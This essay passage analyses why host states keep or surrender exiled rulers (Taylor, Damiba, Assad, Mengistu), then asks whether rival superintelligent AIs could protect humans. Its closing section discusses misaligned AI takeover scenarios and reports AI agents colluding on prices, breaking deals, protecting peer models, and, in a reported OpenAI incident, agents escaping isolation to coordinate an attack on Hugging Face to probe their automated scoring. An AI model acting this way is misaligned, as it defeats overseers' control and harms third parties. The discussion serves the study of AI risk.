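A successor who can't put the old ruler on trial will still want to keep him from coming back. A strict host can do that, which also protects the ruler by lowering what the successor would pay to get hold of him. Suppose a trial would be worth 20 to the successor, and a serious plot by the exile would do 100 in damage. If an unsupervised exile has a 30 percent chance of mounting such a plot, the expected loss is 30, and the successor would pay up to 50 for him (20 for the trial plus 30 to avoid the expected loss). If the host's supervision cuts the chance to 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 5, and the successor would pay at most 25.

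Restrictions make exile unpleasant, but they also help it last. In the earlier example of the host's choice, keeping the guest was worth 30 to the host. The host would therefore hand over an unsupervised exile, for whom the successor offers 50, but keep a supervised one, for whom the successor offers only 25. A quiet guest also does less damage each year to the host's relations with the successor.

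A host's control over an exiled ruler can also make the successor more willing to let him leave. In Escribà-Folch's model, the opposition has a reason to kill a fallen ruler if it fears he will return. Trust that the host will prevent his return weakens that reason.

The ruler may not see it that way while he is deciding whether to go. If a ban on politics lowered the value of a safe retirement from 60 to 45, and fighting on was still worth 30, he would go only if he thought the host at least 67 percent likely to protect him, up from 50 percent. A ruler may also accept strict terms because he doesn't expect them to last, as Amin's hopes of a Saudi-backed return suggest.

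The government that replaces an exiled ruler has to rely on the host to restrain him, and the host can relax its terms at any time. Saudi Arabia had no quarrel with Uganda and wanted Idi Amin to be quiet, but Russia wanted to use Viktor Yanukovych against Ukraine, so his dependence on Moscow made him more dangerous to Kyiv. A new government has more reason to press for an exile's surrender if it believes the host is failing to control him. Burkina Faso pressed Togo to surrender Paul-Henri Damiba, whom it accused of plotting from there.

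## When hosts keep their promise and when they hand the ruler over

Togo handed over Paul-Henri Damiba in January 2026 after sheltering him for more than three years, and Nigeria handed over Charles Taylor of Liberia in 2006 after less than three. Russia has so far kept Bashar al-Assad. Zimbabwe kept Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia even after its army removed the president who took him in. Nigeria and Togo each needed something from a government that wanted the man they were sheltering, while Russia and Zimbabwe needed much less. That difference may explain the outcomes, but at least one other explanation also fits all four cases, and four cases are too few to choose between them.

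### Charles Taylor in Nigeria

Taylor was already facing trial when he accepted exile. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and Sierra Leone's government created in 2002, had charged him with backing rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians there. Its prosecutor made the indictment public on 4 June 2003, while Taylor was in Ghana for peace talks, but Ghana let him fly home. Over the next two months, Liberian rebels shelled Monrovia, the capital, and President George W. Bush said Taylor had to leave.

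President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria offered Taylor asylum in July. Taylor resigned on 11 August, in front of three visiting African presidents, and flew to Nigeria, which gave him a villa in the south-eastern city of Calabar. ECOWAS, the African Union, the United States and Britain supported the arrangement, which required him to stay out of Liberian politics. The warring parties signed a peace agreement a week after he left, giving Nigeria and the other supporters most of what they wanted from his exile.

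None of them could speak for the court, and nobody withdrew the indictment. The American Congress did not treat the deal as binding either. That November it set aside $2 million as a reward for capturing a person indicted by the court, which plainly meant Taylor. Obasanjo's spokeswoman said this came close to state-sponsored terrorism.

Obasanjo decided that he would surrender Taylor only to an elected Liberian government that asked for him. This postponed the problem, because Liberia was not due to hold elections until late 2005. It also allowed Nigeria to say afterwards that it had kept its word.

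Pressure on Obasanjo grew while he waited. The court's prosecutor accused Taylor of interfering in Liberia from Calabar and linked him to an attempt to kill the president of Guinea in January 2005. Obasanjo asked for proof. Two Nigerians maimed by Sierra Leonean rebels sued in Abuja to have Taylor's asylum withdrawn. In May, the US House of Representatives voted 421 to 1 to urge Nigeria to hand him over.

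Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became Liberia's elected president in January 2006. She was in no hurry to ask Nigeria to hand over Taylor, since he still had allies in the new legislature and former fighters all over the country. But Liberia needed American money to rebuild, and the United States wanted Taylor in court, so she made the request in March.

On 25 March Obasanjo announced that Liberia was free to take Taylor into custody. Nigeria did not arrest him, and within three days he had disappeared from the villa. Obasanjo was then on his way to Washington, and the White House would not confirm that Bush would still see him. On 29 March Nigerian officers stopped Taylor's car at a crossing into Cameroon, about 1,000 kilometres from Calabar. Nigeria flew him to Monrovia, where UN peacekeepers arrested him and took him to Sierra Leone the same day. Bush received Obasanjo as planned. Taylor later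 denied that he had been fleeing.

The court convicted him in 2012 of aiding and planning war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 50 years, which he is serving in a British prison.

No evidence has emerged that Nigeria was rewarded for handing Taylor over. It did stand to lose from a threatened snub in Washington, and the timing of Taylor's recapture suggests that the threat mattered. It is less clear whether the threat explains the decision of 25 March, which Obasanjo had been promising in some form for more than two years. By then the war that had made the exile useful was over, so he gained almost nothing from keeping Taylor.

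Muammar Gaddafi, who had once supported Taylor, warned that any head of state might now meet the same fate. Five years later, he received offers of asylum himself.

### Paul-Henri Damiba in Togo

Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in January 2022 and lost it eight months later in another, led by Captain Ibrahim Traoré. He resigned on 2 October on seven conditions, including a guarantee of his own safety and rights. Religious and community leaders took the conditions to Traoré, who accepted them. Damiba left for Lomé, the capital of Togo, the day he resigned. He therefore had promises from both his successor and his host, though Togo never published the terms of its promise.

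At first Traoré did not press for Damiba's return. Samba's *In Burkina Faso, will Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba be extradited soon?* reports that he told national television his government had not wanted "to behave unpleasantly toward a former president". In the same interview, which followed the discovery of an alleged plot, he said that extradition talks with Togo had resumed, but added only that he hoped for a result.

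The fullest account of what followed is APA News' *Burkina confirms Damiba extradition to face multiple crimes trial* (2026). In September 2024 the security minister, Mahamoudou Sana, said Damiba belonged to a network trying to destabilise the country. In October Traoré dismissed Damiba from the armed forces by decree, for alleged dealings with a foreign power and terrorist groups. On 6 January 2026 Sana announced that intelligence officers had foiled a plot set for 3 January. He said the plotters meant to shoot Traoré at close range or mine his residence, then disable the country's drone base and bring in forces from abroad. Sana said Damiba had designed the plan, raised the money and recruited the men. Much of the money supposedly came from Côte d'Ivoire, most recently 70 million CFA francs (about €107,000).

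Only the government that wanted Damiba back has described this plot in any detail. Damiba has not publicly given his side, and the BBC could not reach him, according to The Namibian's *Ex-president accused of murder plot expelled from Togo to Burkina Faso*. He may well have been plotting, since he had taken power by force once before. But a military government that has faced repeated coup scares has reasons to blame someone abroad, whether or not that person is guilty.

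Togo extradited Damiba within days of the request from Burkina Faso. An investigating judge in Ouagadougou, the Burkinabè capital, issued an international warrant on 6 January, and the formal request followed on 12 January, according to JURIST's *Togo extradites former Burkina Faso president accused of corruption and coup attempt*. Togolese police arrested Damiba on 16 January. The Lomé Court of Appeal held a public hearing and approved his extradition that same day, and Togo handed him over on 17 January. His lawyers had one day between his arrest and his handover, whereas Hissène Habré's had used Senegal's courts to delay his case for years.

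The charges suited an extradition request better than the accusations on television did, because a host can easily call an attempted coup a political offence, but not embezzlement. Burkina Faso's justice ministry said in its *Communiqué relatif à l'extradition de Paul Henri Sandaogo Damiba* (2026) that the original complaint included preparations for an attack on state security. But the judge opened the investigation for embezzlement, illicit enrichment, corruption, incitement to commit crimes, aggravated handling of stolen goods and money laundering.

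Togo's court gave three reasons for its decision: an offer of reciprocity, the treaties Togo had joined and Burkina Faso's assurances. Reciprocity meant that Burkina Faso would surrender people whom Togo wanted. The assurances were that Damiba would be kept physically safe, treated with dignity, given a fair trial and spared the death penalty. Togo disclosed these assurances, which it needed to defend handing him over. The Burkinabè justice ministry did not mention them on 20 January when it thanked Togo for its "perfect" cooperation.

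These assurances have the same weakness as the promise Damiba received in 2022. Togo could insist on them only until he was on the plane. Since then it has been able to protest or to refuse to cooperate in later cases, though refusing would also hurt Togo.

Togo also had a good deal to lose from a quarrel with Burkina Faso. Jihadist groups based there have attacked Togo's northern border region since 2021, and Togo's port handles cargo for its landlocked neighbour. The Timbuktu Institute (2026), a research centre in Dakar, describes Togo's government as wanting to work with the military rulers of the Sahel while keeping its ties with ECOWAS, which they have left. Togo probably stood to gain less from reciprocity than from a friendlier neighbour on its northern border, and it had less and less reason to keep a guest who angered that neighbour.

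Critics in Togo thought the country got too little in return for surrendering Damiba. Jean-Pierre Fabre, an opposition party leader, called the charges a pretext and said the surrender violated the rule against returning refugees to danger. The political scientist Madi Djabakaté thought it damaged the foundations of asylum in Africa, and others said it broke with Togolese tradition. These complaints also concern Togo's reputation. A host is supposed to care about its reputation because it may want to mediate again, as Togo often has, and the next ruler Togo invites to live in Lomé after leaving power will know that it surrendered Damiba.

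### What has happened to Damiba since

Little is known about Damiba's treatment since his return. The Timbuktu Institute's *Togo* (2026) reported that official information about his fate was still lacking more than two weeks later. In late October, AfricaLog's *Le rétablissement de la peine de mort pourrait-il concerner Paul-Henri Damiba ?* (2026) still described him as accused of leading the January plot and gave no news of a trial.

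The question in that title arose because Burkina Faso had just restored the death penalty. ABC News' *Burkina Faso's parliament unanimously votes to reinstate the death penalty* (2026) reports that all 71 members of parliament voted on 20 October for a new penal code that allows execution for crimes including terrorism, espionage and treason. Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso Restores Death Penalty* (2026) describes that parliament as unelected. Togo had accepted Burkina Faso's assurance of no death penalty nine months before the vote, even though the cabinet had already approved the bill in December 2025.

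Damiba still has some legal protection. None of the financial crimes he is charged with carries the death penalty under the new code. International law also forbids courts to impose a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the crime, and the alleged plot came before the code. But prosecutors could add a charge of treason, and judges under a military government may not enforce either protection. The country's last known execution was in 1988, so he may be more likely to face ill-treatment or a long secret detention than a firing squad.

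Burkina Faso has one reason to keep its word, which is that it wants other exiles back. It is pursuing 45 people, including former officials, soldiers and journalists, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026), and at least ten of them are thought to live in Côte d'Ivoire. Abdoulaye Ben Méité, a lawyer in Abidjan, said extradition from there is not automatic. Under a 2024 law, the person must not be an Ivorian citizen, the alleged act must also be a crime in Côte d'Ivoire, and the courts can reject the request. If Damiba were executed, lawyers for the 45 would cite his execution against extradition. But bad relations between the two governments may protect the exiles in Côte d'Ivoire more than the courts do, in which case Burkina Faso has little to gain there by treating Damiba well.

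### Assad in Russia

Russia says it took Assad in for humanitarian reasons. On 27 August, a journalist asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, whether Moscow might give him up. She said that he and his family had faced death when power changed hands, and that politics had played no part in the decision to take him in (Карпенко, 2026, *Захарова рассказала, почему Башара Асада приняли в России*).

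The first half of this is credible, given what Syrian rebels might have done to Assad. The second half is hard to accept from a government that had fought for him for nine years. Other rulers who rely on Russian protection were watching, and Assad knew a great deal about how Russia had conducted the war. Leaving him in Damascus would have made the defeat more visible and perhaps led to a public trial involving Russian officers.

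Assad's exile sounds comfortable and closely supervised. Perry (2026), in *Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile*, writes that Assad divides his time between a penthouse in the Moscow City business district and a villa in Rublyovka, a rich suburb where Viktor Yanukovych is a neighbour. He reportedly owns about 20 flats in the city and supports himself with money he moved to Russia while in office. He reads ophthalmology, the field he trained in, and plays computer games. According to Perry, Assad has not gone out into the city since he arrived and did not receive permission to attend his daughter's graduation in Moscow, and Putin has barred journalists from the compound.

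Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and the domestic details may be gossip. The isolation is easier to believe, because nobody has managed to photograph him in exile. That isolation suits Russia, as Idi Amin's silence suited Saudi Arabia, because Moscow also wants good relations with the government that replaced its guest.

Those relations have recovered well. Russia wanted to keep its airbase at Hmeimim and naval base at Tartus, both on the Syrian coast, and the new government in Damascus was willing to negotiate. On 9 August 2026, after about 18 months of talks, the two sides signed a memorandum that turns the Russian military sites into joint training centres. Syria takes over Hmeimim's civilian airport and a commercial berth at Tartus (Arab News, *Syria, Russia reach deal to transfer civilian sites, convert military bases*, 2026).

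Two days later a Syrian court sentenced Assad to death in his absence. That same week, Damascus held a ceremony to greet the first flight from Russia in a year and a half.

In October, Russian deputy foreign minister Georgy Borisenko told the Russian outlet RTVI that Assad's asylum was final and irreversible and that the authorities in Damascus understood this, according to Vetogate's *روسيا* (2026). In the same interview, he said the two governments were preparing detailed agreements on the Russian bases in Syria and might sign them before the end of the year, according to Lenta.ru's *МИД России сделал заявление по российским базам в Сирии* (2026).

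Syria had asked Russia to hand over Assad as early as January 2025, according to people familiar with its first talks with a Russian delegation. It can also rely on an extradition treaty that, as Singh points out, the two countries concluded in 2022, when Assad was still president. Like Sheikh Hasina, he could therefore face a request under his own government's agreement. But Syria signed the memorandum on the bases without getting him. It seems to have decided that it needed a working relationship with Russia more than a trial.

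The death sentence is consistent with that. It satisfies some of the demand for justice at home, and it gives Russia another reason to refuse to return him. A government intent on getting Assad back would probably have looked for a way to promise not to execute him.

### What price would test Russia's promise

Russia loses nothing by calling Assad's asylum final while nobody offers much for him. Obasanjo also sounded firm about sheltering Charles Taylor in 2003. Russia's promise will be tested only if someone offers it more than keeping Assad is worth.

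Syria's best offer would be the bases, which are Russia's main military foothold on the Mediterranean and a staging post for its operations in Africa. If Damascus refused to sign the final agreements unless Russia handed Assad over, Russia would have to choose between keeping bases it uses every week and protecting a man whom Kremlin advisers, in Perry's account, call irrelevant.

I doubt even that offer would succeed easily, because it has its own commitment problem. Once Russia surrendered Assad, it could never get him back, even if Syria closed the bases a year later. Russia would want something Syria could not take away afterwards, such as payment of old debts, or terms that made closing the bases very expensive. Syria would also have to convince Russia that it was ready to lose Russian cooperation over a man who no longer threatens Syria.

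The United States and European governments control sanctions and frozen assets that matter far more to Russia than anything Syria can offer. They could in principle include Assad's handover in a wider settlement, but nothing suggests that they have tried. Any concessions they made to get him would leave them with less to offer Russia in negotiations over Ukraine.

Putin's age may also test the promise, even if Russia's incentives stay the same. He personally decided to grant the asylum, and he turned 74 in October 2026. Assad is 13 years younger, so he will probably have to depend on a successor for protection, one who never promised him anything.

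### Mengistu in Zimbabwe

Mengistu has already been through such a change. His military government killed tens of thousands of suspected opponents in the Red Terror of the late 1970s. On 21 May 1991, with rebels approaching Addis Ababa, he flew to Kenya and on to Zimbabwe. American diplomats had encouraged him to leave, hoping to spare the capital a battle. President Robert Mugabe gave him asylum and a guarded house in a suburb of Harare, and protected him for 26 years.

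Ethiopia's new government repeatedly asked Zimbabwe to hand over Mengistu Haile Mariam, and Zimbabwe refused. He was mostly safe there, though an Eritrean gunman shot at him near his home in 1995 and missed. When he went to Johannesburg for medical treatment in late 1999, Ethiopia asked South Africa to hand him over and human rights groups demanded his arrest, but he returned to Harare before the police acted. He narrowly avoided being arrested abroad, as Augusto Pinochet had been in London a year earlier.

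In 2008 Ethiopia's supreme court raised Mengistu's sentence for genocide from life imprisonment to death. Zimbabwe's main opposition party had said it would hand him over, and in 2009 it joined a coalition government. But Mugabe kept the presidency and control of the security services, and Mengistu stayed in Zimbabwe.

Mengistu remained safe after the army forced Mugabe out in November 2017, which suggests that his protection did not depend on Mugabe's friendship alone. Mugabe's successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, had served in his cabinets since independence and was justice minister when Mengistu arrived. The same party and generals remained in charge, and they shared Mugabe's debt to Ethiopia for its help against white rule. Because the regime stayed in place, the case is weak evidence that a promise can survive a real change of government. In Senegal, where an opponent defeated the president,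 the change went badly for Habré.

Mnangagwa had a motive to reconsider sheltering Mengistu. He wanted better relations with Western governments, and handing over an elderly man convicted of genocide might have seemed an easy gesture. But those governments were asking for fair elections and compensation for white farmers who had lost their land, and none made handing over Mengistu a condition.

Ethiopia's interest in getting Mengistu back had also faded. Hailemariam Desalegn, who had resigned as Ethiopia's prime minister a few months earlier, visited him in Harare in August 2018 and posted a photograph of them smiling together. Hailemariam deleted it after protests. Addis Ababa is roughly 3,000 kilometres from Harare, the two countries trade little, and Mengistu, who had been away for 27 years, was no threat to anyone in power. Zimbabwe has since gained a legal argument for refusing extradition,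 because it abolished the death penalty at the end of 2024.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Taylor in Nigeria | Damiba in Togo | Assad in Russia | Mengistu in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host promised | Asylum if he kept out of Liberian politics | Refuge on unpublished terms | Asylum, by Putin's decision | Asylum, by Mugabe's decision |
| What changed | Liberia elected a president | Burkina Faso alleged a new plot | Syria and Russia repaired relations | The army removed Mugabe |
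| Who pressed the host | The United States, the court and finally Liberia | Burkina Faso | Syria | Ethiopia and human rights groups |
| What they offered | No known reward, but a threatened snub | Reciprocity and assurances about his treatment | Nothing known in return for him | Nothing known |
| What the host did | Gave him up after 2 years and 7 months | Gave him up after 3 years and 3 months | Has kept him for almost 2 years | Kept him for 26 years under Mugabe and then under Mnangagwa |

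A change of government explains only part of this. After Liberia's election, the new government made the request Nigeria had said it was waiting for. But Damiba's successor, Traoré, was in power throughout, and Zimbabwe, the only host whose own ruler changed, kept its guest.

The guest's conduct fits these cases better. Taylor and Damiba were both accused of plotting from exile, while Assad has kept silent and Mengistu stayed out of Ethiopian politics, at least in public. This would fit the earlier argument that a quiet exile is less of a burden to keep. But the accusations came from people who already wanted the two men handed over and so had a reason to make them. Obasanjo gave up Taylor without ever saying that he accepted the accusation.

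Pressure from a great power was decisive at most for Taylor, since no great power is known to have demanded Damiba. A broader explanation is that hosts give way to governments they depend on. This fits both surrenders, because Taylor's host depended on Washington and Damiba's on Ouagadougou. It also fits the hosts that kept their guests, because Russia and Zimbabwe depended little on Syria and Ethiopia, and Saudi Arabia did not need Tunisia when it ignored the requests for Ben Ali. But almost any two neighbours depend on each other for something. If Togo had refused to hand over Damiba, the same explanation could have been made to fit by pointing out that Burkina Faso needs Togo's port.

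The price offered for a ruler is the hardest explanation to check because nobody publishes it. If the hosts of Taylor or Damiba had been secretly paid to hand them over, outsiders could not distinguish that from surrender under pressure. Outsiders also would not know if the hosts of Assad or Mengistu had refused an offer.

With so few cases, an explanation can also fit by luck. If a coin toss decided whether a factor was present in each case, that factor would still match all four outcomes one time in 16. Anyone who tries four such factors has about a 23 percent chance (1 − (15/16)⁴) of finding at least one perfect match. The real chance is higher, because a researcher who knows the outcomes can adjust the meaning of "pressure" or "conduct" until it fits.

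It is also too early to count Assad as a ruler whose host kept its promise. Taylor and Damiba were both still safe after two years in exile. A host with an 80 percent chance of keeping its guest safe each year would do so for two years 64 percent of the time, so Russia's record so far is weak evidence of its reliability. Mengistu's 26 years under Mugabe are much stronger evidence, because such a host would protect a guest that long less than once in 300 tries.

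The four cases are also famous, so they may not be typical. A list of every formal request for an exiled ruler, including those that a host quietly ignored, would provide better evidence. In the meantime, Burkina Faso's pursuit of its 45 exiles may offer a useful comparison. Few of them ever held much power, but the same government wants them all at the same time, so differences in how their hosts respond should reveal more about the hosts.

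## Whether rival AIs could protect humans from one another

Deposed rulers found refuge abroad because other governments held territory that the rulers' successors did not control. Humanity might one day need a similar refuge. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every task, and such systems could come to hold the power that human governments hold now. The main danger is misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended and give human welfare little or no weight. If AI systems controlled every country, no human government could act as host. The nearest equivalent would be a rival ASI that people could flee or appeal to, and that was strong enough to hold off the one threatening them.

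A rival ASI would not need to care about humans to protect them. Russia took in Viktor Yanukovych because he was useful, and an ASI might likewise protect people who produced something it wanted. The economist Henry Thompson formalizes this idea in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He treats a misaligned ASI as a predatory government and asks when it would gain by leaving its subjects something to live on.

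### Thompson's model: sanctions and competition

Thompson's ASI wants only to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy or steal it. If it steals the zinc, humans can either let it keep the zinc or take it back and punish the ASI, for example by limiting its electricity and computing power. The ASI gains most from stealing without punishment, less from buying, and least from stealing and being punished. It will therefore buy the zinc if it expects humans to punish theft.

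Humans will respond to the theft only if they would lose less by responding than they lose from the theft itself. Suppose the theft is a loss of 20. If they would lose 5 by recovering the zinc and punishing the ASI, their threat to do so is believable and the ASI trades. If they would lose 30, they do better to accept the theft, and the ASI steals because it can foresee this. Humans act as their own guarantor here, which they can do only while they still control something the ASI needs.

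Thompson next assumes that the ASI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong neighbours. Each ASI can take anything in its own area and nothing from the others. Humans can move part of their zinc production to a neighbour's area. Each year the local ASI can either steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people leave for good.

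Let S be what the ASI gets in a year when it steals everything, T what it gets from a year of skimming, and s what it can still get each year after people have fled. It gives next year a weight d compared with this year, as the host did in the earlier example. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − d), and stealing is worth S + ds/(1 − d), so the ASI skims if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the later income the ASI would lose by driving people away, and the right side is the extra it would gain by taking everything now. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the ASI holds back if d is at least 0.5. At d = 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 28. The result depends heavily on how much the ASI loses when people leave.

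| Yearly income after people flee (s) | Weight on next year needed for restraint (d) |
|---|---|
| 2 | At least 0.5 |
| 5 | At least 0.8 |
| 6 or more | No weight is enough |

Thompson rules out the last row by assuming that s is always smaller than T.

People who flee in this model still lose zinc to their new host. Thompson ranks their position as worse than being skimmed at home but better than losing everything. They are therefore safest if the threat of leaving works and they can stay. He assumes that the neighbour will take less than the thief did, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If it does not, the refugees can only move again, which requires a third ASI.

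### One ASI, and payment in advance

People may be unable to escape an ASI because they can't travel, the ASIs collude, or one ASI is far stronger than the rest. Thompson argues that even a single dominant ASI would probably tax people instead of taking everything. He borrows the argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a ruler who holds a territory for a long time has an "encompassing interest" in its output. If the ASI takes everything, people have no reason to produce much next year. The condition for restraint is the same inequality, except that s is now low because people have stopped working hard, not because they have left.

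Thompson thinks an ASI would be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. A patient ASI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more. It might also enslave them, and Thompson expects a patient slave-owner to provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output.

However, a long-lived ASI may still be impatient. If it could double its resources every year by investing what it seized, it would value next year's zinc at no more than half of this year's, so d would be at most 0.5. If it could triple them, d would be about 0.33, and in the example it would take everything. Rivalry could make an ASI even less patient, because one that expects an attack needs its resources now. Neighbours give people somewhere to go, but they may also make the local ASI more likely to rob those people.

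In Thompson's last case, an ASI has only one chance to take from humans, so it has no interest in their future output. Humans move first and can choose to produce only enough for themselves, which leaves the ASI almost nothing to steal. It can then either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have not yet made. The ASI will pay if the weight it gives to the later delivery is at least I/E, where I is the value it gets from ignoring humans and E the value it gets from trade. If ignoring them is worth 6 and trade is worth 10, that weight must be at least 0.6. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

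Payment in advance works only if the ASI cannot force people to work, although Thompson himself considers enslavement possible. The ASI must also let them keep the payment after they deliver the zinc, which is easier to believe if they have already used it up.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans cannot impose believable sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the ASI gives little weight to the future. This follows from his model only as long as humans make something the ASI wants and can't get more easily without them.

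### Whether an ASI would need human work

Thompson defends that assumption with the theory of comparative advantage. An ASI might be better than humans at mining zinc, but its computing power could be more valuable for designing spacecraft, so it would leave the mining to humans. Countries trade for the same reason, even when one of them is better at making everything.

The argument is weaker if the ASI can build more machines, because it can then make one for mining and another for spacecraft instead of choosing between them. People also need land, energy and water that machines could use. Suppose machines could work the same mine and farmland and produce 9 a year, while humans can pay a tax of only 6. After seizing the land, the ASI gets 10 in the first year and 9 in every later one. It would then seize the land however patient it was. At d = 0.9, for example, seizure is worth 91 and taxation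 60. Rivals would not protect the humans, because each would also rather have the land without them.

Thompson's model therefore best fits a period when AI systems hold power but still depend on human miners, electricians and dock workers. That period might last decades or only a few years. He briefly considers a self-sufficient ASI, which he thinks would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect, for instance by polluting. Humans could then pay it to stop. But they may have little to pay with, since by assumption the ASI needs nothing they make, and it might still want their land.

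Moving could also be much harder than in the model. A deposed ruler needs a plane and a house, but here whole populations would have to move, and miners can't take a mine with them. A government that is losing people may lock them in instead of treating them better, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after losing millions to the West. An ASI that no human government could resist could presumably close a border more easily.

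### Whether rivals would compete

Even if people could move, rival ASIs might agree not to take them in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "AI collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. It can be tacit, with no communication. Two ASIs could each turn refugees away and see the other doing the same.

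*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that self-interested agents can sustain collusion in repeated games under some conditions, usually including patience, which Thompson relies on to protect humans. Suppose two ASIs each rule half of humanity and competition limits each to taking 6 a year. If they colluded, each could take 8. One of them could cheat by taking only 7 from each half, which would attract everyone and bring it 14 for a year before the two went back to competing. Collusion lasts if 8/(1 − d) is at least 14 + 6d/(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.75. In this example, humans do best if d is between 0.5 and 0.75, because below that range an ASI robs them of everything and above it the two can collude to take more.

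Current models have tried to collude with rivals and have also broken agreements with them. In February 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model then noted to itself that its coordination had worked. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each from a different developer, ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, according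 to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and finished with the highest average balance.

Humans would need rival ASIs to cheat one another in this way, though Sol's first betrayal saved customers only a cent a bottle. The test is weak evidence about much more powerful systems. A vending business that lasts one simulated year gives a model little reason to protect its reputation, and the customers the models were dividing up could always choose not to buy. The test does suggest that models aren't loyal to one another just because they are all AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* offers some evidence to the contrary. In its experiments, models from several developers acted to protect another model without being told to.

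More capable systems might be better at keeping their agreements. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes how they could inspect each other's code, jointly build a more capable arbitrator to check their intentions, or rely on a third system that both already trust. Some researchers have suggested that two AIs could merge their goals into one. But AI systems trained in different ways may find each other as hard to read as humans do, and they lack the evolutionary history that adapted humans for cooperation. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares reading another AI's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

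The first of these essays suggests that commitment may be difficult for early systems and easier for later ones that redesign themselves to be transparent. If so, rivalry would protect humans best at first and less over time, but they would need protection for as long as AI systems held power.

### Whether AIs would leave humans out of a deal

The disagreement over whether several AIs are safer than one predates these tests. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) contrasts two views. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expects a variety of AIs to provide checks and balances like those of the US constitution. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that equally powerful AIs would cooperate so well that they would act as a single power towards humans. Both views could be partly right, because checks and balances among AIs might protect only the AIs.

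*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives reasons to expect several powerful AIs to coexist. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer with a short lead may not have time to get far ahead. Weaker AIs can also combine against the strongest, as players do in strategy games, where shifting alliances often settle into two nearly equal blocs. Even a weak ally is valuable when the blocs are that close. If each held 49 percent of all power and humans held 2 percent, human support could decide the outcome.

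But the essay also suggests the AIs could escape the stalemate by sharing resources in proportion to their power. Two percent of the resources might be ample for humans if the AIs respected that share. Humans could not defend it themselves, so they would need one bloc to care whether the other took it.

Rival human powers have sometimes partitioned weaker neighbours and sometimes preserved them as buffers. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, yet they divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave the centre of Siam independent as a buffer between their empires, although Siam lost large territories to both. An ASI might leave humans their territory as a buffer for the same reason, but only if keeping rivals off the land were worth more to it than using the land.

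In July 2025, AI researchers debated deals between rivals in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over the world. He expected power to be concentrated in one American and one Chinese project, which could make a deal that cut out everyone else. Lukas Finnveden argued that AIs with entirely different development histories might all turn out misaligned, and might then overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

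Tom Davidson asked why rival AIs would deal only with each other, since a single faction that sided with humans could expose the rest. Humans can also make promises through courts and laws they intend to uphold, whereas AIs plotting to seize power by lying and breaking the law have reason to distrust each other. Davidson compared these AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning. He added that a few people could make an AI an offer without everyone's agreement, and that the offer could be modest if the AI gained little from resources beyond a certain point.

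Finnveden supported offering AIs deals but did not expect this to prevent a takeover reliably. An AI that wanted vast resources would want a large share of the future, which humans seem unlikely to offer. Humans might also be unable to tell which faction was misaligned when each accused the others. The AIs would not have to trust one another's promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that humans might not be, but thought people could still recognise some evidence of a plot, such as an AI trying to copy itself out of a developer's computers.

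Davidson's case is strongest while humans still run the courts and own most of what an AI might want. After a takeover, humans could no longer enforce a contract or pay for protection themselves, and an AI that had sided with them would lose little by changing sides. Finnveden's point about bargaining power matters more at that stage, because humans might have no bargaining power while the AIs still had some.

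The largest known case of unsanctioned cooperation between AI agents involved no bargaining between rivals. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, covers the events at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

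One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This shows that separating AI systems may not stop them from working together, but it is weak evidence about whether rivals would do so. The agents ran on several models, but all of the models came from one developer. The agents also had much the same goal, and a trick that fooled the scorer for one could help the others too. They had nothing to divide among themselves, whereas ASIs competing for the same zinc would find it much harder to reach an agreement.

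### Human states that keep their own power

A state still governed by humans would be a more familiar host. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his response to AI 2027 that defences against a hostile AI could work if, among other things, the same AI did not control police and armed forces everywhere. Finnveden thought a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units. That would not help if all the systems turned out to be misaligned and worked together.

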